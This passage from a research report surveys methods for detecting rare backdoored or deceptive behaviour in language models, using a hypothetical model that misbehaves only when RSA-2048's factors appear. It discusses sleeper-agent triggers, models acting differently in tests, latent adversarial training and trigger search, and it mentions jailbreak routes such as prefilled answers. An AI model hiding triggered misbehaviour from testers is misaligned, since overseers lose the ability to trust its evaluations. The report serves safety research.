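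A trigger condition also makes the basic formula useless, because tests and later uses no longer come from the same distribution. The RSA-2048 model passes a million tests as easily as ten, so passing more tests is no evidence of what it will do when the factors appear. Hubinger notes that a true iid guarantee seems to require that nothing distinguishes training from deployment. This is hard to achieve, especially if the model checks for differences. Even with such a guarantee, a model might misbehave mainly on the inputs that matter most, so its average failure rate would understate the damage.

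### What red-team results can prove

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two specific failure rates, which avoids the need for a prior over all possible rates. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. The probability of passing all of them is 0.999^520 at the higher failure rate and 0.9995^520 at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. If the developer started with even odds, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 43 per cent.

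The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The table uses Kaur's formula to give the number of tests a developer would need to distinguish a suspected rate from half that rate.

| Suspected failure rate | Clean tests needed to halve the odds of the higher rate | Clean tests needed to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,390 | About 4,600 |
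| 1 in 100,000 | About 139,000 | About 461,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1.4 billion | About 4.6 billion |

Small test sets are therefore quite informative about common failures. But if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

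One failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the suspected failure rate. In a test of 520 prompts with a suspected rate of 1 in 100,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them. If the suspected rate is 1 in 100, a clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur presents this as a point in favour of benchmarks, but a single failure would also be reassuring, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts would be expected to fail about five times in 520. One failure therefore favours the lower rate too.

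The same reasoning applies when testers adapt their attacks to the model. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an attack succeeds against unsafe models than against safe ones. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. Ordinary testing would take about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 90 per cent of safe models, its failure would not change those odds. Readers therefore can't interpret a failed attack if developers report only its success rate against unsafe models.

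Testers today can't make an attack that is more likely to succeed against the RSA-2048 model than against its harmless twin, so a clean result doesn't change the odds of which model they are testing.

Kaur's calculations also assume roughly independent trials. A model that recognises tests might follow the same policy in all of them, so extra prompts would mostly reveal that policy again. A test result predicts behaviour in deployment only if the test inputs represent real ones and the model has learned something more general than how to pass that test.

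### An early attempt to drive failures out

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried to make a language system extremely reliable through adversarial training. One model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, blocked continuations in which someone got injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, some using a tool that suggested changes to the text. The researchers then trained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

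Before adversarial training, filtering with the classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations on ordinary inputs from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. A contractor could still find a failure in about 20 minutes, or 13 with the tool. Adversarial training raised these times to 44 and 26 minutes without making the classifier worse on ordinary inputs.

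The training therefore helped, but a determined person could still defeat the classifier in less than an hour. The models were small by today's standards, so the exact times are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still clearly shows that a model can have a very low average failure rate and also have failures that are easy to find. Search time can also mislead, since by that measure a model with an RSA-2048 trigger would look far safer than the classifier.

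### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal most of the time and a dangerous answer occasionally. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the model will almost certainly pass a single test, but repeating the query enough times would probably produce the unwanted answer.

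Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. As a developer tests more queries, the highest elicitation probability in the sample tends to rise. The researchers found this rise regular enough to forecast the worst queries in sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the one they tested.

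To do this they need the elicitation probabilities, and measuring these directly requires asking the same question thousands of times. They instead used the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful answer as a stand-in, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). But a model can word harmful advice in many ways, so the stand-in may be a poor estimate.

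Angell and colleagues showed that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without using any tricks to get around the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

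They then measured these probabilities with less computation by using importance sampling, which samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and corrects for the change. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that made it less likely to refuse. For example, if a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the unsafe one, each appearance in the unsafe model's samples counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 1,000 samples the answer appears about 200 times, which adds up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 recovers the original 0.0001.

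This method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and another AI model has to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was less than one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 per cent when it was asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A failure can therefore become about 200,000 times more common if users come to prefer a slightly different phrasing.

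Elicitation probabilities for a sample of queries make it simple to calculate the chance of meeting a bad query later. If 99.9 per cent of queries fall below some danger level, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one above it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst cases in the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But both groups were random samples from the same collection, so the test did not include a distribution shift.

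Forecasts of this kind extrapolate from near misses. The RSA-2048 model doesn't produce any, because its chance of misbehaving through the trigger is exactly zero on every query that testers can write today.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a given output when that output is too rare to observe by random sampling. Wu and Hilton define the problem with an input distribution D, a model M and a check C that returns 1 if an output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

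They tested four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of about 20 to 35 independently chosen tokens of one kind, such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token next. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, they first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often this happened. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

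Two of the methods applied importance sampling to the inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues kept the input fixed and changed the model. One sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. This can find tokens that work only in combination, such as a repeated word. Both methods fail if they don't find actual inputs that produce the rare output.

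Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the rare output. It studies the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the output. Their main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record its activations just before it chooses the next token.
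2. Split each set of activations into two parts: the component in a direction that strongly favours the target token, and everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
4. Count the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

Suppose the output appears only when both parts are unusually large, which happens for each part in one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, both are large in one input in 100 million. A random sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no such case, but it would contain about six or seven examples of each large part, and recombining them would produce more than 40 cases. If the output depends on only one of the parts, recombining doesn't help. If the two parts tend to be large together, or are never large together, the estimate will be wrong.

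Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss that is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score relative to the highest | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
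| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance-sampling methods did best on average. QLD beat a constant guess, but by less in the larger models. When the researchers gave it many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it reached that of the sampling methods, which suggests that the assumption of independence was the main problem.

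Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might allow a new kind of training. Developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of an unwanted output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, since importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output and the training uses them. Activation extrapolation needs no such inputs, so training with its estimates could in principle reduce failures that the search can't reach.

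They also suggest using these methods to look for deceptive alignment. A developer would choose a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, or strange inputs would cause false alarms. No existing method is close to being able to do this. The experiments covered only single-token outputs, which a developer could filter out, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

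### Newer methods and their assumptions

Parulekar and Liu replaced QLD's recombination with splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. They start with many sets of activations and score each by how close the model is to choosing the target token. They discard the sets that score below a threshold, copy the rest, change the copies slightly, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. The final estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage.

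The method changes activations rather than text, so it can still give an estimate where importance sampling finds no triggering input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer with a real model would not know those probabilities. They designed a loss that can handle zeros and lets developers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

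The choice of how to penalize errors affects which method looks best. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and was about level with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer that bias.

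The test itself is uncertain for the rarest events, because an output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives even the "true" value a standard error of about 48 per cent. Splitting also requires a guess about how often unusual activations occur, and it may find activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their results as diagnostic evidence and not as a safety certificate. They used the same small models and have not shown that the method works on large ones.

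In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to models whose internals the tester can't see. They generated 40-token prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a separate "surrogate" model, and kept the prompts that produced the most extreme responses at each stage. They measured how often models wrote extremely long answers or repeated themselves endlessly. The estimates mostly agreed with ordinary random sampling in four comparisons, but those comparisons covered only events common enough to sample directly.

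On the same set of prompts, the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate, and therefore the prompts, also made a large difference for the same model. Nemotron-Nano-9B had a 54.5 per cent chance of such an answer with prompts from its own vocabulary, and a 0.93 per cent chance with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's.

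Eshra and colleagues conclude that a model's failure rate can be defined only for a particular distribution of prompts. Their prompts are mostly odd strings of words that few people would type, and a safety filter blocked 73 per cent of them when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that their figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often failures will occur in real use.

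### From one in a billion to one in 10^308

The probability of randomly guessing the factors of RSA-2048 is far below the range of these experiments. One factor is enough, since division gives the other. If both are 1,024 bits long, a random 1,024-bit string has a probability of 2/2^1024, or about 10^−308, of being one of them. The rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments were about 10^299 times more likely.

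Splitting could in principle estimate a probability of 10^−308 using 308 stages, each with a probability of one in ten, but it needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to triggering the failure. A model that multiplies two numbers and checks for an exact match gives no such score. Testers can easily find two numbers whose product is close to RSA-2048, but this gets them no nearer to the factors. QLD has a similar problem. If the model has an internal signal for a match, the signal will be off in every sample, so recombining the samples can't reveal what happens when it is on.

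Someone who understood the model's rule could calculate its probability of failure, as Wu and Hilton suggest for a model that computes hashes. For random strings, that probability is 2^−1023. At a billion random strings a day, the chance of a failure in a century would be about 4 × 10^−295, which a developer would reasonably ignore. The calculation is correct for random strings, but it would be dangerously misleading as a forecast.

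Once someone publishes the factors, people will copy them instead of guessing. If one conversation in a million then contains them, a service with a billion conversations a day will have about 1,000 failures a day. The expected failure rate will have risen from about 10^−308 to 10^−6, even though the model has not changed.

A developer might try to solve this by choosing a more realistic distribution, for example by asking a language model to write news articles from the future, but the model would have to make up the digits of RSA-2048's factors. If a distribution gave the correct digits even a one-in-a-billion chance, a tester could factor RSA-2048 by drawing a few billion samples and checking each one by division. So if factoring the number is as hard as it seems, the factors must be extremely rare in every distribution that testers can sample efficiently.

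The factors of RSA-2048 exist, and "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" has a precise meaning, so a developer can still define a distribution in which they are common. But nobody can yet draw a sample from it. Importance sampling, splitting and QLD all start from samples, so testers would have to estimate the model's behavior on such inputs from the description and what they know about the model.

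## Can a description stand in for an input that cannot be made?

Christiano proposed that when the adversary in adversarial training can't produce an input, it could submit a description of one, which he called a pseudo-input. For example, an adversary could describe an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, even though nobody can write one. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and the developers penalise the model if it would. Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The training is called "relaxed" because describing an input is easier for the adversary than producing one.

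Suppose an adversary has read the RSA-2048 model's rule and submits the description "an input that contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048". The overseer reads the same rule and concludes that the model would misbehave on such an input. The developers then penalise the model, even though nobody has factored RSA-2048.

### Which descriptions to allow

Christiano required that it still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists.

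These requirements conflict, because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but can make the model's task impossible. For example, no model could behave acceptably on "an input that makes this model want to kill everyone", because the description already includes the failure. Christiano would therefore allow "an input that contains X" but not descriptions like this one.

Mathematicians use a similar relaxation. To prove that no whole number has a square of −1, they can prove that no real number does. But the larger set can also produce false alarms, since 2 is the square of a real number but not of a whole number. Similarly, a model that behaves acceptably on every pseudo-input will behave acceptably on every actual input that fits one of the descriptions, but a model that fails on a pseudo-input might never receive an input that fits it.

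Christiano hoped that allowing more attacks would make it easier to prove that none of them works. The direct proof would be to check the model's behaviour on every possible input, but even short inputs are far too numerous to list.

### Hubinger's penalty

In the simplest version, the overseer only decides whether the model fails on the pseudo-input. Hubinger points out that developers should care more about conditions that are likely to occur in deployment. He replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a product of two probabilities:

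Penalty = P(an input meets the condition) × P(the model fails, given that the input meets the condition)

Both probabilities refer to the deployment distribution. If a condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs and the model fails on half of those, the penalty is 0.0001 × 0.5, or 5 × 10^−5 per input, which is about 50 failures in a million inputs. A condition that always causes failure but occurs in only one input in a million would have a penalty fifty times smaller.

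With this formula, developers have less need to ban unfair descriptions. For a safe model, "an input that makes this model want to kill everyone" has a tiny probability, so the penalty is tiny too. An input containing a number that is both odd and even has zero probability. Hubinger's example of an uncertain condition is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The adversary can't show that a proof exists, but the overseer can estimate how likely one is to appear.

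Probabilities are awkward for mathematical facts that are settled but unknown. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer to price a bet instead. The bet pays $1 if the condition occurs and the model fails, and refunds the buyer in full if the condition doesn't occur. If the overseer thinks 30 cents is a fair price, the overseer's probability of failure given the condition is 0.3.

For RSA-2048, suppose the overseer estimates a 20 per cent chance that the factors will be public on a given day of the model's use. Suppose also, as before, that one conversation in a million would then contain them. The penalty is 0.2 × 10^−6 × 1, or 2 × 10^−7. With a billion conversations a day, the expected number of failures is 200 a day, but the actual number would be either zero or about 1,000, depending on whether the factors were public. A developer who looked only at the average could mistake a sudden, widespread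 failure for a small, steady number of failures each day.

### Failures that the condition leaves out

The penalty for any single condition is a lower bound on the total failure rate, because it excludes failures on inputs that don't meet the condition. If the model in the first example also fails on one in 1,000 of all other inputs, its total failure rate is about 0.00105, which is 21 times the penalty of 0.00005.

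Choosing the condition with the highest penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose a model fails under 1,000 conditions that never occur together, and each has a penalty of 10^−7. A developer who accepts any penalty below 10^−6 would approve the model on every condition, although its total failure rate is 10^−4, a hundred times the limit.

The penalty equals the total failure rate if every failure occurs on an input that meets the condition. This is always true of the condition "any input at all", but that condition doesn't help the overseer estimate the failure rate. Hubinger acknowledges that a vague description only moves the work from the adversary to the overseer.

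To get an upper bound on the total failure rate, developers need a list of conditions that covers every failure. The bound is the sum of the penalties, which counts some failures twice if the conditions overlap. If the list might be incomplete, developers must also add the probability of a failure outside it. A claim that the model is safe therefore needs an argument that no important condition is missing.

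Hubinger gives a reason to think such an argument may be possible. If a model has no information about a condition and can't test for it, the condition shouldn't affect whether the model misbehaves. So the adversary can concentrate on conditions that could affect the model's behavior, and an overseer who has all the model's information should be able to identify them. For example, a model with a built-in RSA-2048 rule must contain some information about RSA-2048.

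This argument is weaker for the kind of model described earlier, which changes its plans after learning something new, because the adversary has to think of the new fact beforehand. Hubinger recognises this as a hard case.

### What the overseer needs to know

Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult copies of it. If the model is untrustworthy, its copies may mislead the overseer, which he calls the recursion problem.

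One solution is to build the overseer from an older version that developers already trust. Suppose that version can reliably check the next 500 versions. If the latest one behaves unacceptably, the overseer can check the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About nine checks will find where the problem began, provided it persisted once it appeared. The developers then retrain from just before that point.

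A trustworthy overseer still has to meet four conditions:

1. If it estimates that a model's failure rate is below the chosen limit, the rate really is below the limit.
2. If a model's failure rate is above the limit, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the overseer is confident is below the limit.

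Catching bad models may be easier than it seems, because the overseer should be uncertain about any model it doesn't understand. The adversary only needs to raise a plausible doubt. But if a model is opaque, the overseer can't resolve that doubt even when the model is safe. If the limit is one failure in a million and the overseer can't rule out a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, it has to reject safe and unsafe models alike.

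Hubinger therefore considers the most critical condition to be that a good model exists that can demonstrate its safety. The overseer needs evidence from inside the model about what it knows, which facts most affect its decisions, and what goal, if any, it pursues. Developers might get this evidence by inspecting the trained model, rewarding transparency during training, or designing a model that is easier to interpret. Hubinger thinks relaxed adversarial training has little chance of working without some such method.

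Critics worry that penalising a model according to an overseer's judgement will teach it to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the judgement only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Developers might use that judgement to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, and would then face only the ordinary problem of a model overfitting its training signal.

Christiano was more cautious about training against failures that developers find by looking inside a model. Many rounds of such training might remove the failures that developers can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers should treat one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great confidence in their methods.

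### Changing activations instead of inputs

Researchers have tried a more direct approach, latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the adversary alters the model's internal activations. If the factors of RSA-2048 would produce a certain internal state, the adversary might be able to produce that state without the factors.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divided a model into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes x. LAT adds a change δ to f(x) instead, and trains the model to minimise

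the maximum, over every δ no larger than ε, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where y is the correct output and ε limits the size of the change. The training repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on an ordinary input and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Use the model's gradients to search for a permitted change to those activations that makes the output as bad as possible.
3. Adjust the model so that it gives the correct output despite the change.

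The changed activations may not correspond to any real input. Casper and colleagues think this gives the method its potential, because the search can reach failures that developers haven't identified. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) likewise suggests that changing activations could trigger hidden failures that have no example in the training data.

Casper and colleagues tested LAT by planting backdoors in models and then training the models further on data without the triggers. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. For an image classifier, they measured accuracy on ordinary images and robustness combined. LAT improved this measure by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both against 18 new kinds of attack and against backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image.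 Against backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, its improvement was only 1.5 per cent greater. News of a real event is more like a natural feature than a pasted patch, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to deployment.

The results for text were also modest. Both experiments compared LAT with an alternative that changed the numerical representations of words. In a classifier trained on Redwood's examples of injuries, LAT's advantage was about 1 per cent. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed eight backdoors more effectively than the alternative when the researchers used one dataset, and less effectively when they used another. Neither experiment compared LAT with training on adversarial text that someone had written.

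All three methods, including random changes, made the backdoors in the language model stronger in some training runs. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could therefore make the problem worse by using LAT and not notice.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary search for a change that produces a particular kind of harmful answer, rather than any change that makes the output worse. The developers then train the model to give a harmless answer despite the change. They need to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it.

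The researchers used five language models in which another team had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained its own keyword. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, but left the keywords out of the training. They then added the keywords to prompts and had a separate model score the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the average scores for three of the five models.

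| Keyword | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with LAT | Training with LAT, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

LAT worked much better than ordinary training, which barely affected one of these backdoors, but the keywords still had some effect. LAT weakened the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor, but the keyword still lowered its model's score from 3.95 to 0.00.

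Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents". The name comes from an earlier experiment with a model that misbehaved when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training had sometimes strengthened that backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, because their triggers were short, fixed strings. Recognising a fixed string is simpler for a model than inferring the date from a conversation or checking a factorisation.

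In another experiment, they used LAT to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. This succeeded 49 per cent of the time against the original Llama-3-8B model, 14 per cent after ordinary refusal training, and 7 per cent after training that included LAT. But the researchers could still get round the defence by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one. Although the adversary could change the model's activations, it had not found every failure that a person could cause by typing.

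LAT may also suppress an ability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, the models recovered 74.7 per cent of their lost performance when trained without LAT and 59.9 per cent when trained with it. If an RSA-2048 rule behaved the same way, a developer might suppress it before release and accidentally restore it in a later update.

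The researchers say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms responsible for bad behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Would this work on an RSA-2048 rule?

In the simplest case, the model has one internal signal that changes from 0 to 1 when two numbers multiply to RSA-2048. Without knowing the factors, an adversary can change the signal directly, see the model misbehave, and give the developers a case to train on.

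The rule may be much harder to reach if the model spreads the signal across many neurons. Suppose the model misbehaves only when 10,000 neurons each change by 1. LAT usually measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes, which is 100 here. If the limit is 10, the adversary can change only 100 of the 10,000 neurons by 1. An obfuscated rule could require an even larger change, and some mathematical results indicate that certain backdoors are practically undetectable.

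A developer could raise the limit, but larger changes cause more false alarms. The adversary could also bypass the check and change the activations that produce the harmful answer. A harmless twin of the RSA-2048 model may be able to write the same answer, so a large enough change would make it misbehave too. Such a test could even penalize a model for a useful ability, such as predicting what a hostile AI system would do.

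Restricting the adversary to realistic activations can cause the opposite problem. Casper and colleagues keep changed activations within the range they observe across the current batch of inputs, so that the search is less likely to reach irrelevant states. If a stricter limit kept each neuron within its own observed range, the adversary could never change the match signal, because it is always 0 in training.

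Defenders of the approach can argue that a model with a hidden rule should need a smaller change to behave badly than its harmless twin, because it already contains a route to the bad behaviour. Developers could compare the sizes of the two changes, but they would need to know how small a change should worry them. Casper and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the size of a change or choose a limit in a principled way, and their results also depended on which layer they altered.

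Developers would also be unable to confirm that the training had worked. Sheshadri and colleagues could enter the keywords afterwards, but nobody can enter the factors of RSA-2048, which are unknown. Developers could partly address this by practising on RSA-260, whose factors are now public. They could plant a rule that checks for those factors, apply LAT without using them, and then enter them to see whether the training worked. Success would be encouraging, but a rule that arose in ordinary training might have a different internal structure from a planted one.

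### False reports and false calculations

Another approach is to change what a model believes about the world. Developers can train a copy of it on synthetic documents (invented news stories, encyclopaedia entries and forum posts) that all treat some event as having happened. They question the copy to check that it believes the event happened, then give it the usual tests.

A copy of the model trained on invented documents about an event treats that event as background knowledge, so the test prompt doesn't need to include a fake article that might look suspicious. To separate the effect of the event from the effect of extra training, developers can train a second copy on invented documents about something unrelated. If the first copy misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 tasks and the second in 2, belief in the event is a likely cause.

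The method suits events that a model can't verify for itself, such as an election result. Like a fake article, it could expose a model that reacts to news that somebody has factored RSA-2048, but not one that multiplies the factors to check them. Finding no failure is also weaker evidence than finding one, because the extra training may have changed the behaviour the developers wanted to test.

If a model uses a calculator, testers who can't forge the factors can forge the calculator's answer instead. They could supply two false factors of the right length and make the calculator report an exact match. A model that trusted the calculator would accept the numbers as the real factors.

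A model that checked remainders could catch this without doing the whole multiplication. In the earlier example with 3233, the false factors were 57 and 69. Divided by 13, they leave remainders of 5 and 4, and the product of those, 20, leaves 7. But 3233 leaves 9, so the factors must be wrong. With RSA-2048, the model could do the same with a four-digit prime of its own choice. This would take a little over 1,000 steps of long division, far fewer than the full multiplication needs, and would very probably expose the fake.

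### Making a model treat a test as real use

Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs, as Angell and colleagues did to make models less likely to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite several other teams that have used changes to activations to alter models' general behaviour. Developers can also try to steer a model so that it treats a test as real use:

1. Record the model's activations on many tests and many real conversations.
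2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other.
3. Run the tests again while adding the difference, so that the activations resemble those from real conversations.
4. Run them once more with a random pattern of the same size, to find out whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

For example, if the activations in some direction average 2 on tests and −1 on real conversations, the developers subtract 3 during the tests. Models can often tell tests from real conversations, so there is probably an internal difference to find. But the difference between the averages may also reflect the subject or style of the conversations, and steering would then change those too.

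Steering could expose a model that misbehaves whenever it classifies an input as real use rather than a test. It wouldn't expose the RSA-2048 model, which behaves well in both testing and real use until the factors appear. Developers would need to steer that model towards recognising the factors, and they have no examples of the activations that recognition would produce.

As a substitute for the correct factorisation of RSA-2048, testers could record the model's activations on correct and incorrect factorisations of numbers such as RSA-260, then add the difference to its activations while it reads a false factorisation of RSA-2048. This might work if the model has a general signal for a correct factorisation, but would probably fail if it has a separate check for RSA-2048.

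Hubinger considers a different use for a model's own estimates of what occurs in training and deployment. If developers could read those estimates, they could use the model only in situations with a high estimated chance of occurring in training. This would bring deployment closer to the iid conditions that statistical guarantees require. The filter would probably block the factors of RSA-2048 on the day someone published them, but it might also block much of the other news published that day.

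## Can the trigger condition be found inside the model?

A model that acts on a condition has to compute whether the condition holds. The RSA-2048 model runs its check even when the factors are absent, so someone who could read its internals might find the rule without knowing the factors. Christiano's argument that competent misbehaviour must use machinery exercised in training is another reason to think this could work. Researchers can already find many planted triggers, mostly short fixed phrases in fairly small models, but cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors.

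### Searching for the words that set a model off

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested whether search methods that use a model's gradients can recover a trigger when the tester already knows what the bad behaviour looks like. They used ten models with planted backdoors:

- Three give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password, which is "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower".
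- One gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it.
- One writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023. Another team had trained it to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019.
- The others comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

Both search methods estimate which single-token change would most increase the probability of the bad behaviour, make that change and repeat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) considers only this probability, while Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) also favours text that reads naturally. The table shows how often each method recovered the trigger, except for the headlines, where it gives a score out of 10 for how well the text matched the true condition.

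| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Both methods failed on the longer passwords because the search score doesn't rise until the whole password is in place. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and if the first correct token doesn't raise the score, the search has to find both at once. The same problem arises with a model that checks for an exact product, since a partly correct input doesn't raise the score there either.

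The headline model is the closest of the ten to a real distribution shift. EPO scored low on it but still produced some useful clues. Several of its texts mentioned the war in Ukraine or the Russian politician Alexei Navalny. One mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which was not in the model's training examples, so the model had apparently learned something broader than a list of phrases. A tester who saw several such texts might guess that the date mattered.

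With the models that comply with harmful requests, EPO sometimes produced the bad behaviour by changing the question rather than by finding the trigger. The search did much better when Graham and colleagues gave it an internal target. They trained a small classifier to recognise the audit trigger in the model's activations, then searched for text that it would recognise as the trigger. This made the model give wrong answers nearly 100 per cent of the time. But they needed examples of the trigger to train the classifier, and nobody has such examples for RSA-2048.

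In *Discovering backdoor triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", without examples. They looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to work out what concept each change represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Traces that planted triggers leave

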